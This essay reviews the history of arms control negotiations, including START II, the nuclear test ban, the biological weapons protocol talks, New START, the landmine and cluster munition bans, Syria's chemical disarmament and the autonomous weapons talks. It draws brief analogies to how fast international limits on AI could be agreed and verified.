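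Some of these setbacks were temporary. Deputies returned to the treaty within months of the Kiriyenko quarrel, and again after the strikes on Iraq. NATO enlargement gave them a lasting argument against ratification, because they feared that the alliance might move nuclear weapons closer to Russia while Russia's conventional army was falling apart. The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Growth Blamed for Treaty Inaction* reported that the Duma's Communist speaker, Gennady Seleznyov, said in May 1998 that Russia would have ratified START II if NATO had not expanded. Most American officials thought Russian politicians were using the treaty to gain leverage over NATO.

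The delays did the most damage by giving American policy on missile defence time to change. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, as amended in 1974, allowed each country a single defensive site with at most 100 interceptors, so that neither could protect itself from retaliation. In August 1998 North Korea fired a missile over Japan, and in January 1999 the Clinton administration announced that it would seek changes to the ABM Treaty. Multiple-warhead missiles are a cheap way to overwhelm defences, so START II would have taken away Russia's best response to an American missile defence just as the United States might start building one. Yuri Maslyukov, a leading Communist, had warned that Russia might have only 300 warheads by 2010. If it had so few, even a limited defence could cast doubt on its ability to retaliate.

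### A second vote that never came

By 1997 the delay had also made the 2003 deadline unrealistic, so the two governments signed a protocol moving it to the end of 2007. The protocol also needed the Senate's consent, and Clinton decided not to submit it until the Duma had approved the treaty. He also held back several 1997 agreements that clarified what the ABM Treaty allowed.

The Duma approved START II on 14 April 2000 by 288 votes to 131, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russian Ratification of START II* (2000). But under its ratification law, the treaty couldn't take effect until the United States had approved the protocol and the ABM agreements. The law also made an American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty grounds for leaving START II.

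So the Senate's 87 votes in 1996 were no longer enough. Clinton would have needed a second vote, and some senators now wanted the ABM Treaty to lapse. The Acronym Institute warned that the Duma's approval might be a "false dawn". Cirincione (2000) thought the Senate was unlikely to accept any agreement that limited missile defences, and that Russia would surely reject any agreement that met the Senate's conditions. In Putnam's terms, the two countries' win-sets no longer overlapped, although both legislatures had voted for START II.

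The Senate never approved the package. On 13 December 2001 George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia declared it was no longer bound by START II. According to Bellona (2002), Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov denied this was retaliation, saying the American defence system existed only "in virtual space", but some foreign ministry officials blamed the United States.

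By then Bush and Putin had signed their short treaty of May 2002, which limited each side to 1,700–2,200 deployed long-range warheads by the end of 2012. Its ceiling was lower than START II's, but it dropped the ban on multiple warheads. A State Department spokesman said the president was "not terribly concerned" about how Russia deployed its warheads. Russia kept many of its multiple-warhead missiles and later built new ones. The United States still reduced its Minuteman missiles to one warhead each by 2014.

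### Unequal terms or Russian politics

One explanation for the loss of START II is that its terms favoured the stronger side too much to last. Cameron makes this argument in *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), mainly about START I. He says American negotiators used the language of "strategic stability" to single out the land-based missiles Moscow relied on, while leaving American submarines, bombers and cruise missiles much less restricted. An internal Soviet analysis concluded that the proposed limits would wreck the structure of Soviet forces without affecting the American one. William Crowe, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told President Ronald Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

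Cameron counts three of the five main disputes in the START I talks as American wins, one as a compromise tilted towards the United States and one as a Soviet win. One American win was over missile defence. In 1989 Moscow stopped demanding new limits on space weapons as a condition of a treaty, and settled for a unilateral statement that it might leave START I if the United States left the ABM Treaty. In 2000 the Duma wrote a stronger version of this link to the ABM Treaty into law. Cameron adds that START II targeted land-based missiles even more than START I did.

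Kühn describes how such terms can become fragile. Economic pressure made Moscow cooperate, and Russia's weakness let Washington pursue the policies it preferred. Russians came to see the results as unequal, called for renegotiation and increasingly broke the rules. If this is right, a window that opens because one side is weak will tend to produce terms that side later tries to undo. A country that accepted limits on AI because it was short of advanced chips might do the same once it could make its own.

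Others think domestic politics in Moscow decided the outcome. When the General Staff held meetings on START II in June 1998, the organisers expected more than 150 deputies but fewer than 50 came, which does not suggest that most saw the treaty as a grave threat. Pikayev reported in a Carnegie Endowment article that some deputies might reject START II because Maslyukov had linked it to new International Monetary Fund loans, and they wanted Russia to be free of the fund. Liberals who had supported the treaty for years might refuse to help a government that now included Communists. By the time the Duma approved the treaty, its warhead limits had not changed, NATO had enlarged and fought in Kosovo, and American missile defences were closer. The main changes in the treaty's favour were in Moscow, where Yeltsin had left office and the Communists were weaker.

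Eric Edelman, a former Pentagon official, also puts much of the blame on Russia in a 2021 paper for CSBA, an American defence think tank. He attributes the wider decline of arms control to the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles, Putin's authoritarian turn, Russian violations and the rise of China. He points out that there was still enough goodwill in 2002 for a quick new treaty, although the US had decided to leave the ABM Treaty. But most of the deterioration he describes came after 2003, so it explains the loss of later agreements better than the loss of START II.

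Unequal terms can't be the whole explanation, because Russia ratified START I in 1992 and that treaty remained in force until it expired in 2009. But the Duma's vote to ratify START II in 2000 doesn't show that the complaints about it were only a pretext. Boese writes that many Russian politicians who disliked the treaty had come to see it as possible leverage to save the ABM Treaty. They could safely vote for START II because it would take effect only if the Senate accepted their conditions.

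The 2002 treaty let each country choose its own mix of weapons, and the Duma approved it within a year. This fits the argument that START II's terms were unequal, although Putin also had a far more obedient Duma than Yeltsin's. Russian politics probably explains most of the delay in ratifying START II, and the terms help explain why Moscow abandoned it so readily.

### A test ban with 44 vetoes

The end of the Cold War also opened a window for a ban on nuclear testing. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990 and the United States in 1992. Negotiations began in January 1994 and could draw on nearly two decades of work by seismologists. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty set a deadline of 1996 for finishing the ban. The test ban treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996, and the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all signed that day.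 It bans every nuclear explosion, however small, and provides for a worldwide monitoring network and on-site inspections.

The test ban treaty takes effect only after all 44 states named in it have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Several governments wanted the ban to cover India, Pakistan and Israel, which had nuclear programmes outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the rule gave each of the 44 a veto, including India, which objected to being named and refused to sign.

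If each of the 44 states had a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all of them would ratify would be about 10% (0.95^44). Requiring fewer ratifications would have let the treaty take effect without some of the countries that mattered most. An AI treaty's drafters would face the same choice if they listed every country with large computing centres.

### Two weeks in the Senate

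Clinton sent the test ban to the Senate in September 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on it for two years. In the summer of 1999 Democrats publicly demanded hearings and a vote, although they didn't have the two-thirds majority needed to approve the treaty.

On 30 September the Republican majority leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered a vote within days, and the Democrats agreed to a slightly later date. Jon Kyl and other Republican opponents had been quietly counting votes for months and already had more than the 34 needed to defeat the treaty. Supporters had less than two weeks to win over dozens of senators, many of whom had barely looked at it.

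When it became clear that the Senate would reject the test ban treaty, Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. But the Senate had set the schedule by unanimous consent, so a few opponents were able to block the change. On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with four Republicans in favour. According to Dannheisser, in *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*, it was the first arms control agreement the Senate had rejected in the nuclear age. Johnson, Kimball and Lewis note in *CTBT in Crisis* that 92 signatories had met in Vienna a week earlier to discuss how to bring the treaty into force sooner.

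Earlier presidents and Senate leaders had usually avoided such defeats. Bunn points out in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End* that the Senate sometimes delayed votes on important arms control treaties until they had enough support, as with the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas and germ warfare.

Lott said the vote was about the substance of the treaty. Kimball (2009), in *Learning from the 1999 Vote on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, Part 2*, puts more weight on supporters' miscalculations, deep partisan divisions and many senators' failure to understand the main issues. He had helped lead the campaign for the treaty, so his account is partly an admission of the campaign's mistakes. He adds in the third part that senators had too little time to resolve their doubts.

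The opponents had a substantive case. Cole (1999), in *Strategic Weapons*, reports that more than 50 former generals, defence secretaries and other senior officials argued against the test ban treaty. They said that existing technology couldn't enforce it, that it would restrain only law-abiding countries, and that the United States would lose the ability to check its warheads by testing them.

Supporters accepted that monitors might miss a very small explosion but doubted a country could gain much from tests that small. The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* (1999) argues that by rejecting the treaty, the Senate also denied the United States the benefits of the monitoring network and inspections.

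Later evidence mostly favours the treaty's supporters. In October 2006 the unfinished monitoring network detected North Korea's first nuclear test, even though the explosion's yield was below one kiloton. American laboratories have also maintained US warheads without nuclear explosions since 1992. But senators couldn't have known how this would turn out in 1999, when the programme to replace testing with computer models and laboratory experiments was still new. Explosions far smaller than North Korea's also remain hard to detect.

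### The test ban today

Russia and China said in 1999 that the Senate's vote would not change their plans to ratify, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Aftermath Of US Senate CTBT Rejection* (1999). Russia ratified in 2000, but China never has. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification, saying it wanted to match the American position.

By the end of 2025, 187 states had signed the test ban treaty and 178 had ratified it, but it still lacked nine of the 44 ratifications it needed to take effect. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed without ratifying, Russia had withdrawn its ratification, and India, Pakistan and North Korea had never signed. In October 2025 Donald Trump said he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons again, although his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

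Much of what the test ban treaty was meant to achieve has happened anyway. Its monitoring network is operating, and by the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country to have announced a nuclear explosion this century. However, on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force.

### How the Chemical Weapons Convention passed

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons and opens chemical plants to inspection, only two and a half years before it rejected the test ban. The vote on 24 April 1997 was 74 to 26, with 29 Republicans in favour. Lott was already majority leader, Helms already chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, and Republicans held almost the same number of seats as when the test ban failed. The convention had nearly failed in September 1996, during the presidential election campaign, when the White House saw that it would lose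 a planned Senate vote and asked Lott to call it off.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's entry-into-force rule put pressure on senators to approve it. The convention would take effect 180 days after any 65 states had ratified it. Hungary became the 65th on 31 October 1996, so the convention would start on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. If the United States stayed out, it would have no seat on the governing council, and American chemical companies would face trade restrictions. The test ban put no such pressure on senators because it couldn't take effect without the United States.

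The White House also used the extra months to win votes. It agreed with Republican senators on 28 conditions and accepted a reorganisation of foreign policy agencies that Helms wanted, although he still voted no. It also had the support of the main chemical industry association and of Bob Dole, the former Republican leader whose opposition had helped stop the vote in 1996.

In 1994 James Woolsey, then head of the CIA, told senators that he couldn't be highly confident of detecting violations of the convention, especially small ones. Enough senators accepted this risk, probably because the convention required them to give up less than the test ban did. Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons in 1985, whereas many Republicans wanted to keep the option of nuclear testing.

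The Chemical Weapons Convention also benefited from having been negotiated by the Reagan and first Bush administrations, whereas the test ban was Clinton's own treaty and came to a vote eight months after his impeachment trial. These differences make it impossible to tell whether better preparation would have won the test ban 67 votes. Supporters could at least have checked how many senators were on their side before demanding a vote, as the White House did in 1996 when it withdrew the chemical weapons treaty in time to try again.

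## How talks ran out of time: germ weapons, North Korean missiles and New START

START II and the nuclear test ban at least had texts that leaders could sign. In three other cases, the policy window closed before governments agreed on a text. These were efforts to add inspections to the ban on biological weapons, end North Korea's missile programme, and replace New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons.

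### Inspections for germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides no inspectors to check that countries comply. In 1991 the United States blocked talks on adding inspections because it thought international inspectors could never verify such a ban. Over the next three years, governments learned of large Iraqi and Soviet germ weapons programmes, they finished a chemical weapons treaty that included inspections, and Bill Clinton became president (Ward 2004, *The BWC Protocol*). In September 1994 the convention's members agreed to negotiate a binding protocol, and a group began work in Geneva in 1995. It had a technical study of possible measures to start from, but no draft protocol.

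Clinton said in 1996 that the group should aim to finish by 1998. From 1997 it worked on a "rolling text", a draft that kept disputed wording in brackets and had grown to 343 pages by 2001. On 30 March 2001 the chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered his own compromise, known as the composite text. He hoped governments would adopt it before a review conference in November. Chairs had broken deadlocks in talks on chemical weapons and nuclear testing in the same way.

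Under Tóth's text, states would declare the sites most useful to someone making germ weapons. Inspectors would visit some of these at random and could make further visits to clear up doubts about a declaration. A government that suspected a violation could ask for an investigation of a particular site or an unusual outbreak of disease.

On 23 and 24 July 2001, speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks backed the text as the basis for a decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*. The next day the head of the US delegation, Donald Mahley, said his government could not support it "even with changes". Most other countries then saw no point in continuing. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, write that delegates couldn't even agree on a report of their work because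 they disagreed about whether to blame the United States.

### Missed cheating and trade secrets

In the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), Mahley argued mainly that inspectors would miss cheating. Relatively few factories can make the ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment, so governments can declare all of them and inspectors can visit regularly. But almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. The United States alone had thousands of these, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. States would declare an almost random selection, and inspectors would visit a random sample of it, mostly in countries unlikely to be cheating.

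Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 50 of them and receives five visits a year. A secret programme at a randomly chosen site would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of a visit in any year. Even if inspectors came, they might find nothing. Ward points out that the equipment for a devastating attack could fit in one room, and that a government could grow the germs in an ordinary factory within days of deciding to use them.

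Mahley also said that visits would endanger the secrets of innocent companies. A plant's capacity reveals the size of its market, and its efficiency may come from how its equipment is arranged. A company could hide sensitive things from the inspectors, but that might look suspicious, and the company could never be sure what the inspectors had inferred. He had similar worries about American research on defences against germ weapons.

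Rosenberg, in *Allergic Reaction*, published shortly before the American decision, answered that the protocol was designed to raise suspicions that intelligence agencies could follow up, not to catch every cheat. She cited Douglas MacEachin, a former deputy director of the CIA, who thought a government making germ weapons would ideally hide the work in a commercial plant, where its purchases of equipment would look normal. If it had to declare that plant, it would have to move the work somewhere with worse cover rather than risk a visit. This is a good answer to the 1 in 2,000 calculation, because cheats don't choose their hiding places at random.

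On trade secrets, Rosenberg noted that other countries had reported 12 trial visits and had found in every one that inspectors could protect confidential information. The host government would control access, and inspectors could not take samples on ordinary visits. American drug companies already let in inspectors from their own government and from countries that bought their products. Mahley himself had told Congress in September 2000 that he was confident of protecting company secrets.

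The replies are more convincing about trade secrets than about cheating. The trial hosts presumably had no weapons programme to hide, so the visits couldn't show whether inspectors would have noticed one. But the United States was partly responsible for the weaknesses it complained about. Rosenberg says it had insisted on exemptions for biodefence sites and on the ban on samples. Inspectors checking limits on AI would also be restricted by what they could find. Their job would be much easier if the dangerous work needed a few very large data centres than if it could happen in thousands of ordinary ones.

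### Who ended the protocol talks

Ward, who was deputy head of the US delegation until February 2001, thinks the talks would have failed whatever the United States did. The group worked by consensus, and governments had agreed on its mandate in 1994 by including something for everyone. Russia got a discussion of definitions, which it used to propose amounts of germs that a country could hold without arousing suspicion. The mandate also included scientific cooperation for developing countries, and Iran, China, India and Pakistan used that discussion to attack Western export controls.

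The same disputes returned when Tóth presented his text. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious outbreaks. Pakistan wanted the right to refuse any investigation on national security grounds, and Iran said there would be no protocol unless the parties settled the question of trade. On 4 May 2001 a group that included China, Pakistan and Iran, but not Russia, called for a return to the rolling text.

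Others saw less of a crisis. Rissanen (2001), in *Hurdles Cleared, Obstacles Remaining*, reports that the spring session ended with applause. Rosenberg says China, Iran and Pakistan had criticised the text without rejecting it, and that the American delegation's silence let them use the United States as a shield. Governments could easily praise the text in July because reports since April had suggested that Washington would reject it. Any of the objectors could still have blocked the protocol, but after the American rejection none of them had to decide whether to do so.

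It is also unclear how much the 2000 presidential election mattered. Secretary of State Colin Powell said the Clinton administration would probably have reached the same conclusion as George W. Bush's. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, replied that the Clinton administration would have "embraced" the protocol. Ward and Rosenberg disagree about almost everything else, but both describe Clinton's officials as badly divided for years. Pearson and colleagues count only 16 American working papers among more than 450 submitted to the group, compared with 44 from Britain and 78 from South Africa.

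A few months after the talks collapsed, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, but the Bush administration still did not return to the protocol. Governments are still discussing how to verify compliance with the convention, which is one of a working group's seven subjects. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported in September that the group had only five days of negotiation left before it had to send its recommendations to a review conference in 2027.

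### Missile talks with North Korea

North Korea fired a missile over Japan in August 1998, which opened a window for a deal with Washington. In 1994 North Korea had agreed to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel and two nuclear power stations, but that agreement did not cover missiles. After the launch, Clinton asked William Perry, his former defence secretary, to review American policy. Perry concluded that the regime was not about to collapse. He recommended offering it better relations in exchange for limits on its nuclear and missile programmes, with confrontation as the alternative.

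Perry took the offer to Pyongyang in May 1999. Four months later, North Korea suspended missile tests for as long as the talks continued. *At the Door to the Hermit Kingdom* (Albright, 2003) describes this as typical of North Korean officials, who would do nothing for months, then make a decision and expect an immediate response. A round of talks in July 2000 ended in stalemate, with the United States refusing to pay $1 billion a year for a halt to missile exports (Los Angeles Times, *U.S.-N. Korea Talks End in Stalemate*).

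In October 2000, a month before the American election, the North Korean leader Kim Jong Il sent his second most senior military officer to Washington to invite Clinton to Pyongyang. Secretary of State Albright went first, later that month. Kim answered her team's written questions without consulting the expert beside him. By her account, the terms then stood as follows:

| Subject | Position after Albright's visit |
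|---|---|
| Missile exports | Kim would end them, including existing contracts, in return for compensation |
| New long-range missiles | Kim said he would not need them if another country launched North Korea's satellites |
| Missiles already deployed | Kim said he could do little about them; the United States wanted to phase them out |
| Verification | Kim ruled out inspections inside military units and left the rest for later talks |
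| Compensation | Albright avoided discussing specific amounts |

When experts met in Malaysia at the start of November, the American team proposed a short joint statement by the two leaders, with the details in confidential letters. The two sides had no time to negotiate a full agreement before Clinton left office. The American team's leader, Robert Einhorn, said afterwards that "significant issues remain to be explored and resolved", and the two sides scheduled no further talks, according to CBS News' *No Accord In N.Korea Missile Talks*.

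Wendy Sherman, who had taken over from Perry, spent much of December waiting to fly to Pyongyang to seek more concessions. Clinton was willing to go himself, but he was also trying to get an agreement between Israel and the Palestinians and decided he couldn't do both. He invited Kim to Washington instead, and Kim declined.

On 6 March 2001 Powell said the new administration would pick up where Clinton had left off. Bush contradicted him the next day, saying that North Korea was untrustworthy and that nobody could verify a deal. His administration was not ready for serious talks until the summer of 2002, and by then it had evidence that North Korea was secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. The 1994 agreement soon collapsed. The suspension of missile tests lasted longer, and North Korea did not launch another long-range missile until July 2006.

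### How close the missile deal was

According to 38 North's *Bad History* (2017), Perry later recalled that the United States and North Korea had reached a "full verbal agreement" by October 2000. Sherman wrote that they were "tantalizingly close". But after the November round, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. - DPRK Missile Talks Make Little Progress* judged that the two sides had probably settled too little to justify a visit by Clinton.

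Much of this disagreement comes from people having different deals in mind. Morton Halperin, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, explained the choices at a briefing that the Arms Control Association published as *Bush's Deferral of Missile Negotiations With North Korea* (2001). He had no doubt that North Korea would stop testing long-range missiles and would agree not to develop or deploy them. He said that a test ban alone would be worth the cost of launching a few satellites, and that the United States could verify it without entering the country. Removing the shorter-range missiles would require far more inspection and compensation, and he wasn't sure North Korea would agree to it.

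A ban on long-range tests was probably within reach, but the Clinton administration was still trying for a wider agreement that was not. Albright writes that it would have insisted on including missiles already deployed. She had only about twelve weeks left in office after her trip, and the two countries had not agreed on how to check those missiles. The administration might have done better to settle for the ban on missile tests and leave the rest to Bush.

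Most of the people who said the deal was close had worked on it, so they had reason to see it as a lost opportunity. The uranium programme also suggests that North Korea might have cheated on any promise that was hard to check. It had a much better record on long-range tests, which other countries could easily see.

### Replacing New START

Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. The treaty took effect in February 2011 for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. Negotiators therefore had until February 2021 to replace it, or until February 2026 with the full extension.

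They spent very little of that time negotiating. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, counts only two serious attempts to negotiate after 2011. American and Russian officials held "strategic stability" talks, but usually only twice a year for a day or two, which left time for little more than reading out formal statements.

Working groups met in the summer and early autumn of 2020, and Sokov thinks they nearly succeeded. Donald Trump's administration wanted a freeze on all nuclear warheads, including short-range ones. In October Russia offered a one-year freeze, but the two governments had not agreed on how to verify it when Trump lost the election in November. In February 2021, two days before New START was due to expire, Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it for the full five years. The extension clause kept the limits in place without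 a new treaty, but it could be used only once.

By September 2021 the two governments had set up two working groups, one on the aims of future arms control and the other on weapons and actions with strategic effects. Sokov calls their discussions in December 2021 and January 2022 promising. The groups did not meet again after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

Accounts differ on which country halted the dialogue. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* says Russia withdrew, while *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* (Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva, 2025) says the United States suspended it. Sokov's chronology shows how both accounts could arise. In the spring of 2022 the United States refused to resume the meetings, although Russia was willing. In 2023 the United States changed its mind, and Russia refused.

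Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, and the United States suspended its own part in the treaty's verification measures in response. Both countries still seemed to be keeping to the numerical limits at the end of 2025. That September, Putin had offered to observe them for at least another year after the treaty expired, though without inspections or data exchanges. Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", but Fella and colleagues found in December that his government had still not formally replied. Some Republicans wanted it to reject or ignore the offer. The Quincy Institute wanted Trump to accept it and add a way to check compliance.

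New START expired on 5 February 2026. Trump turned down the offer that day and called for a new and better treaty. Later that month Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the treaty's limits as long as the United States did.

Putin's offer resembled the reciprocal unilateral measures of 1991. Trump could have accepted it with a one-sentence statement, without negotiations or a Senate vote. Treaties take a long time to complete, which explains why there was no new one by February 2026, but not why the two countries failed to agree even on Putin's offer.

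### Elections, deadlines, linkage and lost interest

The change of president in 2001 most clearly damaged the Korean talks. Bush inherited an unfinished deal and put it aside within two months. North Korea had known the date of the 2000 American election but left its most serious offer until a month before it. Bush's election mattered less for the germ weapons protocol, which already faced determined opponents in Washington and several other countries. The 2020 election ended that year's New START talks but also brought in a president who wanted to extend the treaty.

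Deadlines helped when there was already something to adopt. Biden and Putin could extend New START in its last days because the 2010 treaty included an extension clause. Tóth produced a compromise under pressure from the November 2001 review conference deadline, but the deadline didn't resolve governments' disagreements about inspections and trade. In 2026 there was no draft treaty to finish before the deadline.

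Linkage to other issues caused trouble in two of the cases. The 1994 mandate tied inspections to trade from the start, so countries that cared mainly about export controls could hold up the whole protocol. The New START talks had no such built-in link, but the war in Ukraine stopped them. Sokov argues that stopping them was a political choice, because Richard Nixon negotiated the first limits on long-range missiles with Moscow while the Soviet Union was arming North Vietnam. Jimmy Carter chose the opposite course after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, withdrawing a signed treaty from the Senate. The Middle East talks of December 2000 were not linked to North Korea's missiles, but they took up the time Clinton would have needed for a summit.

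Loss of interest is harder to show. One rough measure is how much time Washington and Moscow spent negotiating on arms control, whether or not they signed a treaty. Sokov, who advises governments to keep talking even when they are deadlocked, estimates that the two negotiated for all but about five years from 1969 to 1991, but for only about five years in total from 1992 to 2025. That is a fall from roughly three-quarters of the time to about 15%.

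Sokov doesn't list the periods he counted, and he excludes the short stability meetings. His figures also make the later decades look somewhat worse than they were, since governments have less reason to negotiate while a recent treaty is in force. But that hardly excuses how little they negotiated in the years just before New START expired, when a replacement was clearly needed.

Fella and colleagues trace the decline to the collapse of the Soviet Union, after which stable relations with Moscow seemed less urgent to Washington. Sokov adds that during the Cold War both sides expected their rivalry to last for decades, so they had reason to make it safer. He thinks Russia and the West now each believe they can win soon, or fear that the other believes it can. A government that expects to win a race in AI within a few years has the same reason to put off negotiating.

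## How the choice of forum and legal form affects speed

Any government could hold up the biological weapons protocol, because the group negotiating it worked by consensus. People who want an agreement can get around such vetoes by changing who has to agree, or they can settle for a less binding promise, which needs less approval at home. Either change can cut the time it takes to reach an agreement from years to months or even weeks, but often important countries stay out or the promise is easy to drop.

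### Landmines

Governments make many of their rules on particular weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different types of weapon. Its members decide by consensus. On 3 May 1996, they ended a conference in Geneva with stricter rules on landmines but no ban on anti-personnel mines, which a person sets off. More than 40 states already wanted a ban, according to *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998). Maslen and Herby both worked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and attended the final negotiations on the ban.

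Canada invited supporters of a ban to Ottawa to plan their next step. At the end of that meeting, on 5 October 1996, Foreign Minister Lloyd Axworthy challenged governments to return and sign a treaty before the end of 1997. This surprised the delegates, since only about 50 governments had publicly backed a ban. In December 1997, 121 governments signed the treaty in Ottawa, 14 months after his speech and 19 months after the Geneva conference.

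Austria had a draft ready within weeks, drawing on the CCW talks and the Chemical Weapons Convention. It took comments and made the revisions itself, so governments responded to one country's text instead of building a joint draft full of bracketed, disputed wording. In June 1997, 97 governments signed a declaration in Brussels supporting a comprehensive ban. Only those governments could vote at the final negotiations in Oslo that September, and a two-thirds majority could decide if they couldn't reach consensus. Other states, the UN, the ICRC and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines could attend as observers. The talks took less than the three weeks Norway had set aside. They also drew a lot of press attention because Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against landmines, had died the day before they opened.

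The United States wanted an exception for Korea, where it counted on mines to slow a North Korean invasion, and another for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other delegations refused, and the United States didn't sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out too. Under the CCW's rules, the United States could have blocked the treaty until it got its exceptions.

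The coalition was more flexible about deadlines. The deadline for destroying stockpiles grew from one year in Austria's first draft to four in the treaty, and the deadline for clearing minefields grew from five years to ten, with extensions for badly affected countries. Poor countries with many mines could therefore join without the coalition weakening the ban itself.

Disagreement over verification could have delayed the landmine ban. Some governments wanted inspections like those in earlier disarmament treaties, while others thought a humanitarian treaty hardly needed any. The ICRC urged them not to let this question delay the ban, because states had largely respected earlier humanitarian rules that had no verification. Governments eventually agreed to report on their stocks and minefields, and to allow fact-finding missions when there were doubts about a member's compliance. These measures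 were probably enough for landmines, since a hidden store of them would rarely decide a war, but they would not be enough for a country worried that a rival was secretly training a much more powerful AI system.

The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Adoption of the Convention* records that the treaty took effect on 1 March 1999, six months after the fortieth ratification. The treaty now has 162 members, but ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have withdrawn, citing regional security. All five are next to or near Russia, which never joined and has used mines widely in Ukraine.

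The treaty's drafters expected that a country might want to leave during a war. A member can withdraw on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the fighting stops. Ukraine therefore had no quick legal way to leave. It announced that it was suspending the treaty, which the rules don't allow, and researchers found that it had also used mines.

### Cluster munitions

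In November 2006, CCW members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs, many of which don't explode until somebody disturbs them. So Norway invited supporters of a treaty to Oslo the following February. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, by Wan, Tefera and colleagues, lists what the new process did differently: governments committed to a common goal before negotiating, gave themselves two years, allowed voting and included civil society groups. They adopted a treaty in May 2008 and signed it that December. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) suggests that the landmine ban probably helped make this possible.

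The drafters also made it easier for American allies to join by letting members take part in military operations with countries that still use cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions* (2026) counts 124 member countries, but the United States, Russia and China are again not among them. Russia and Ukraine have both used the weapons in their war, and from 2023 the United States supplied them to Ukraine. Lithuania left the treaty in March 2025.

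### Syria's chemical weapons

On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of opposition-held suburbs of Damascus. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to more than 1,400. President Barack Obama had warned a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a "red line". He prepared to strike the Syrian government but first asked Congress for approval, and seemed likely to lose the vote. On 9 September, Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that President Bashar al-Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons. Russia, Assad's main protector, took up the idea within hours.

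On 14 September, 24 days after the attack, the United States and Russia agreed on a framework for removing the weapons by the middle of 2014. The UN Security Council made the plan binding on Syria on 27 September.

Syria joined the existing Chemical Weapons Convention, so nobody had to write or ratify a new treaty. The convention already had definitions and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). UN inspectors were in Damascus on the day of the attack to investigate earlier reports, and in mid-September they confirmed that sarin had been used. The Pentagon had also been building a transportable plant for neutralising chemical agents since early that year. It later installed the plant on a ship because no country would host the work.

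Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It missed several deadlines, but the last of the declared chemicals left the country on 23 June 2014. By then Russia had annexed Crimea and its relations with Washington had collapsed, so the removal continued after the political conditions that produced the deal had ended.

However, Syria had not declared everything. Investigators later concluded that government helicopters had dropped chlorine on a town in April 2014, while the removal was still under way. They also blamed the government for a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, after which Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The OPCW set up its own team, which found that the Syrian air force had killed 43 people with chlorine in Douma in 2018. After Assad fell in December 2024, the new government began to cooperate. In 2025 the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might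 have been involved in the programme, compared with the 27 that Assad's government had declared.

A slower negotiation probably wouldn't have prevented this, because inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention normally start from a country's own declaration. Chlorine is also an ordinary industrial chemical, so a country can legally own it as long as it doesn't use it as a weapon. Removing 1,300 tonnes of chemicals from a country during a civil war was still very valuable, even though it wasn't the whole arsenal.

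The agreement to disarm Syria is a poor precedent for mutual limits on AI, because the United States and Russia gave up no weapons of their own and Syria was under threat of attack. The closest AI equivalent would be an agreement between the United States and China to keep dangerous AI systems away from terrorists or other states. They might reach that agreement much faster than one to cap their own companies.

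### Autonomous weapons

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further instructions from a person. Ten years later they told an expert group to draft elements of a possible agreement, by consensus and "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The group's Dutch chair started a draft in 2024, and by September 2026 more than 70 states had accepted the group's work as a basis for negotiations.

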